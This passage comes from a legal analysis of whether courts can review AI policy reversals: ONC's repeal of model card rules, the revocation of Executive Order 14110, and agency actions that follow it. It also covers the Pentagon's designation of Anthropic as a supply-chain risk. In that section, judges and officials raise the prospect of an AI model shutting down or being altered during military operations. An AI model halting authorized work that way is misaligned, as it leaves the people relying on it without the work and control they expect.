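ONC can answer that NHTSA had found airbags effective, whereas ONC only predicted that model cards would improve care and has never found that they do so in practice. Its complaint about missing evidence covered administrators as well as clinicians, and a shorter card would still impose costs on certified developers alone. A court would probably accept this answer if ONC gave it in the final rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC acknowledged the value of transparency and removed the requirement anyway. Acknowledging that value would not be enough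 after *Ohio v. EPA*, so the outcome could depend on how the final rule answered the comments about purchasers.

ONC's decision to keep the privacy and security criteria makes its position on the cards harder to defend. Providers had warned that without those criteria they would have to check for the features themselves, and Gayed reports that small and rural providers were most worried because they had the least power to demand the features in a contract. They are unlikely to have more power to demand a vendor's training data. Gayed argues that the distinction is justified because buyers cannot easily verify security, while how a vendor explains its AI is a design choice. But the hospitals in California's inquiry could not easily verify what vendors told them about their models either. ONC might have good reasons to treat the two differently, such as the greater harm from a data breach,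 but it would need to have given those reasons in the rule.

### Leaving safety to other regulators

An agency may reasonably decline to duplicate another agency's work. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Of the two federal protections ONC named, only the nondiscrimination rule applies to those tools, and it does not address an alert that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

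The nondiscrimination rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. As the California Department of Justice explains, it requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use variables such as race, sex, age or disability. A provider that did not build the tool needs that information from the vendor. ONC would therefore be relying on a duty that is harder to perform once the model card rule is repealed.

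California also argued that ONC had considered the burden on developers but not the new burden on providers. This may be the best example of the proposal missing an important aspect of the problem. The omission is less damaging if the final rule addressed it, for instance by explaining that providers can ask vendors for the few facts Section 1557 requires instead of relying on a 31-item card.

### The forecast from 2024

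Under *Fox*, ONC had to give a fuller explanation if its new findings contradicted its old ones. In its proposal, ONC cited its earlier forecast, the 2024 analysis, and asserted that the expected savings and benefits had not appeared. The California Department of Justice objected that ONC supported this claim only by repeating that it had found no evidence.

The objection has some force, because less than a year of use was too short to test the forecast. ONC's explanation would be better if it identified the assumption it no longer believed, perhaps that hospitals would change what they bought after reading the cards. Still, an agency can revise a prediction like the 2024 forecast without proving it wrong.

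Reliance interests are a weaker ground for a challenge. Some hospitals may have built their approval procedures around the cards, but they had less than two years to do so, far less than the car dealers in *Encino*. They can also still ask for the same information in contracts.

### The case for upholding the repeal

ONC repealed the requirement openly and on policy grounds. It did not claim that HTI-1 was unlawful, so a challenger could not win just by persuading a judge that Congress had authorized the model cards. ONC also cut the number of removals from 34 to 14, which suggests that it took the comments seriously, even if it rejected those about AI.

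The program is voluntary, which also helps ONC. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it aims to run the program in "the least burdensome manner that supports an administration's policy goals". That fits Justice Rehnquist's view that a new administration may reassess the costs and benefits of its programs. The APA still applies to a voluntary program, and certification matters to nearly every hospital, but ONC has a reasonable claim to decide which features its certificate should require.

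The repeal's effect on innovation is also a matter of prediction. ONC expects developers to invest more when compliance costs less, while the California Department of Justice expects hospitals to adopt more AI when they can see evidence that it works. Both could be right, and a court would normally let ONC choose between them.

The removal of the model cards would probably survive in court if the final rule gave a real answer to the comments about purchasers and narrower alternatives. The removal of the risk management requirements looks more vulnerable, because the finding that clinicians do not read the cards has little to do with risk management. A judge might send only that part back to ONC and leave the rest of HTI-5 in force.

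### Who could sue?

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the repeal causes and a court can remedy. Developers have little to complain about, because the repeal relieves them of work. Their trade group, the EHR Association (2026), said it was still evaluating HTI-5 but was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

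A hospital would probably be the best plaintiff. If its vendor stopped providing model cards, the hospital would have to pay for its own testing or negotiate for the information, and would still have to comply with Section 1557. The government could argue that the vendor, rather than ONC, caused the injury. But in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the census case, the Supreme Court accepted an injury that depended on how other people would predictably respond to a government decision. A small hospital could support its case with evidence that its vendor had refused to keep supplying the cards. Its case would be weaker if the vendor kept providing them voluntarily.

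California could sue as a health care provider, since its state university runs hospitals. Its attorney general also values the cards as a source of information for enforcing state law, but losing that information is a less direct injury than a hospital's extra costs.

Patients would find it harder to establish standing, because they would have to show that a particular tool was likely to cause harm and that a model card would probably have prevented it. Advocacy groups would also have difficulty. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors and medical associations lacked standing to challenge the FDA's decision to loosen restrictions on an abortion drug. The doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug, and the associations could not create an injury by spending money to oppose the decision.

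A hospital could wait until HTI-5 has taken effect and see whether its vendor withdraws the cards before suing. The general deadline for APA suits is six years, and under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that period starts when the agency's action injures the plaintiff. But a court might be more reluctant to restore the requirement after developers had spent years building software without it.

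## Does the test reach executive orders and the actions that follow from them?

ONC has to give reasons for its rules because it is an agency. The President is not an agency under the APA, so he or she does not have to pass the State Farm test to revoke an executive order on AI. If an agency then changes its own rules on the President's instructions, it usually has to pass the test.

### Why the President is exempt

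The APA defines an agency as "each authority of the Government of the United States", apart from Congress, the courts and a few other bodies. The definition doesn't mention the President, and the Supreme Court considered whether the APA covers him in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). After the 1990 census, the Commerce Department counted overseas federal employees, most of them in the military, in their home states. This moved a House seat from Massachusetts to Washington State, and Massachusetts sued. Justice O'Connor wrote that, out of respect for the separation of powers, the Court would not apply the APA to the President unless Congress expressly said so.

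Massachusetts could not challenge the Commerce Secretary's part in the decision under the APA either. The Secretary's report was not final agency action, because the President could still order changes before sending the figures to Congress. An agency's work can therefore escape review if it only leads up to a decision by the President.

*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) rejected one argument for avoiding *Franklin*. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. They argued that officials had violated the base-closing statute's procedures, that the President therefore had no power to accept the officials' list of bases to close, and that acting without that power violated the Constitution. Chief Justice Rehnquist answered that a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. He added that when a statute leaves a decision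 to the President's discretion, courts cannot review how the President exercised that discretion.

### One line in a list of 78

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also gave agencies many tasks, such as writing technical standards.

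President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, on January 20, 2025, in Executive Order 14148. The revocation is one line in a list of 78 orders and memoranda (Federal Register, 2025). In the order's statement of purpose, Trump attacked diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

An agency could not repeal a rule this way. It would have to explain what was wrong with requiring safety reports, and probably why it did not keep that requirement and drop the rest of the rule. Trump did give a reason three days later in Executive Order 14179, which described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation", but the APA did not require him to give one.

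### What a challenger can still argue

A President must still obey the Constitution and have the power to issue an order. Challengers usually sue the officials who carry the order out. In *Youngstown* (1952), steel companies sued the Commerce Secretary after President Truman ordered him to seize their mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held that Truman lacked that power. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit blocked President Clinton's order barring federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced strikers, because it conflicted with labor law.

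In these cases the courts did not ask whether the President had weighed the evidence sensibly. Claims that an official acted entirely without power also rarely succeed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called such a claim against an agency "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

The revocation of Order 14110 would be especially hard to challenge in court. No statute had required Biden to issue the order, so Trump did not need a statute to revoke it.

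Some scholars want courts to do more to review presidential action. Kathryn Kovacs, in *Constraining the Statutory President* (2020), argues that *Franklin* was wrong and that the APA should apply when a President regulates under a statute. The APA's text gives her some support, since Congress listed exceptions to the definition of "agency" and did not include the President. *Presidential Administration* (2001), which Elena Kagan wrote before she joined the Supreme Court, proposed a narrower change. It would have kept *Franklin* for powers that Congress gives to the President personally, but allowed ordinary review when a President directs the use of a power that Congress gave to an agency. Lisa Manheim and Kathryn Watts, in *Reviewing Presidential Orders* (2019), argue that courts lack a settled framework for these cases and need one because Presidents now make so much policy by order.

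Kovacs's argument best fits the reporting requirement in Order 14110, because that requirement regulated private companies. Most of the order instructed the President's own subordinates, and it is harder to see why a new President should have to justify giving them different instructions.

### When an agency carries out the order

Section 5 of Order 14179 required White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify actions that might hinder the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

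That last phrase is common in executive orders and makes them difficult to challenge directly. In *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that an order with such a clause does not direct an agency to break the law, because the agency must follow any statute that forbids what the President wants. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (July 2025). It let an order on mass layoffs take effect because the order itself was probably lawful, but expressed no view on the layoff plans that agencies would write.

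The same clause helps people who challenge agency actions that follow from the order. The APA is an applicable law, so an agency that rescinds a rule under Order 14179 must still use notice and comment and give good reasons. ONC cited the order when it proposed HTI-5, but also gave its own reasons.

In *State v. Su* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that a Labor Department rule was subject to arbitrary-and-capricious review even though it carried out an order from the President. Biden had ordered a $15 minimum wage for workers on federal contracts, and the department wrote a rule to put the order into effect. Nebraska and several other states sued. The department argued, as other agencies have, that it needed no reasons because the President had already decided. The court rejected that argument and held that the department had failed to consider alternatives.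 It also held that the President lacked the power to set the wage.

On January 20, 2025, Trump told agencies to stop issuing permits and other approvals for wind projects until they finished reviewing the government's practices. The agencies stopped, and a group of states sued. The agencies conceded that they had considered only the President's instruction. In December 2025, Judge Patti Saris in Massachusetts vacated the halt. She found that it was final agency action, even though the government called it temporary, and that obeying the President was not a sufficient explanation.

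Other courts have been more sympathetic to the government. The Tenth Circuit in 2024 and the Fifth Circuit in 2025 disagreed with the Ninth about whether the President could set the contractors' wage. Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025. In *Tulare County v. Bush* (2001), a federal judge in Washington refused to review restrictions that the Forest Service had imposed under Clinton's proclamation of a national monument. The judge reasoned that the Forest Service was only carrying out the President's decision, and that a President should not have to do everything personally to remain outside the APA.

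Kagan's distinction explains most of this disagreement. Congress gave the President the power to create monuments, but it gave agencies the power to approve wind projects. A President can tell an agency how to use its power, but the agency must still use it as Congress required. The distinction makes *Su* harder to defend, because the procurement statute gives power to the President, and the Labor Department could hardly have chosen a different wage once Biden had set it at $15.

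Most AI rules come from agencies using powers that Congress gave them, so they resemble the wind permits. An agency that repealed such a rule and cited only Order 14179 as its reason would probably lose in court.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco applied State Farm to an AI decision that did not involve repealing a rule (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

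Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

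On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give way. The next day Trump told every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3, under a statute meant to protect military computer systems from sabotage.

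Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. Lin found the designation unlawful too, because the statute concerns covert sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process.

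She then found the designation arbitrary and capricious. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on military systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic could send a sabotaged update, but so could many of the government's other software suppliers.

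The Pentagon also appeared not to have considered milder measures. The statute required it to determine that none was reasonably available, and Hegseth wrote that none was, without discussing any. One obvious option was to use the ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

Finally, Lin relied on the census case and found that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael completed his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and the day after the designation he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

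Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had no power to issue his own instruction. Lin cited *Dalton* and found that Anthropic's brief references to procurement statutes and to Congress's control of spending were not enough. But she ruled against the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies that had obeyed the instruction. The APA forbids agencies to issue orders that the law does not authorize, and these orders were unlawful because they violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. This part of the ruling therefore does not depend on how well the agencies explained themselves. Five other agencies, including NASA and HHS, won on this claim because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision.

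Lin vacated the designation and Hegseth's directive. She also granted a permanent injunction, because vacatur alone would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's instruction again. The Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

### A different result in Washington

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged that decision separately in the D.C. Circuit. The court ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations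 to fail.

The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand, but the judges clearly differ about how far to trust the Pentagon's account of the risk. Katsas is concerned about how a restricted model might behave, whether or not Anthropic can reach it remotely. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar criticism of Lin's decision, arguing that it gives too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin's order allows. The courts disagree about whether it also justifies a formal designation.

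On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed Lin's March 2026 preliminary injunction in the San Francisco case, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

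Lin's ruling did not cover Anthropic's designation under the 2018 act. After the ruling, Michael said that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

### Export controls on AI chips

The government has undone other AI policies since January 2025, and whether State Farm applies to each one depends largely on its legal form.

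The AI Diffusion Rule is a weaker case for a challenge than it first appears, because the Commerce Department's announcement that it would rescind the rule did not repeal it. The department published the rule in January 2025 to limit exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most capable closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced the planned rescission, told its officers not to enforce the rule, and promised a formal notice later. The rule stays in the regulations until the department publishes a rescission.

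In most fields, an agency that abandoned a major rule by press release would be open to legal challenge, but 50 U.S.C. 4821, a section of the 2018 export control statute, exempts what the department does under that statute from the APA's rulemaking procedures and judicial review provisions. The department can therefore drop the Diffusion Rule without notice and comment, and nobody can ask a court to find its reasons arbitrary.

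Plaintiffs can still bring constitutional claims, or claim that the department acted without any legal authority. A Chinese textile company made the second kind of claim in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), after the department put it on a trade blacklist over forced labor. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company's request for a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown, as such a claim requires, that the department violated a clear command in the statute.

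Because of the exemption, an AI company could not have used State Farm to challenge the Diffusion Rule when the department adopted it, and a supporter of the rule cannot use State Farm to keep it in place.

### Memoranda, guidance and unfinished rules

Order 14179 also required the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to revise two Biden-era memoranda within 60 days, one on how agencies used AI and one on how they bought it. OMB replaced both in April 2025. The new memorandum on use still requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, but it defines the category differently.

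OMB is an agency, so *Franklin* does not exempt it from review. But these memoranda instruct other agencies and have few direct legal consequences for anyone outside the government, so a court would probably find no final agency action, or no plaintiff with a concrete injury. Someone who lost a benefit because of a badly tested AI system would do better to challenge the decision to take away the benefit.

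The test can, however, reach a memorandum that has immediate effects outside the government. In January 2025, OMB told agencies to pause a wide range of grants and loans. Nonprofit groups that depended on the money sued, and a federal judge in Washington blocked the pause after finding that it was probably arbitrary.

In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed from its website a 2023 guidance document on how employers could check hiring software for discriminatory effects. The document explained existing law and did not bind anyone, so employers have the same duties without it. A challenge to its removal would be stronger if the guidance had created a program that people relied on, as the DACA memorandum did.

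A proposal that never became a rule has even less protection. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the largest AI models to report regularly on their training runs, safety tests and security, but it never issued a final rule. An agency that has only proposed a rule has not yet concluded that the rule serves Congress's purpose, so dropping the proposal is much closer to inaction than to a repeal.

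Supporters of the reporting rule could petition the department to adopt it, and a court can review a refusal. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court described this review as extremely limited. The states seeking limits on greenhouse gases from cars still won, because the Clean Air Act specified what the EPA had to consider and the agency had relied on other factors. No statute gives the Commerce Department comparably specific instructions about reports on AI training.

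### The White House Accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. If Trump or a later President abandoned it, there would be no rule to repeal and no agency decision for a court to review. A company that broke its promises would not violate the APA, because the statute applies only to the government.

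An agency could change this by giving the commitments legal force. For example, if it refused contracts to companies that had not hired an outside auditor, a company that lost business could ask a court whether the agency had the power to impose that condition and had explained it properly. Dropping the condition later would also be an agency decision, and the agency could not defend it just by saying the Accord had been voluntary.
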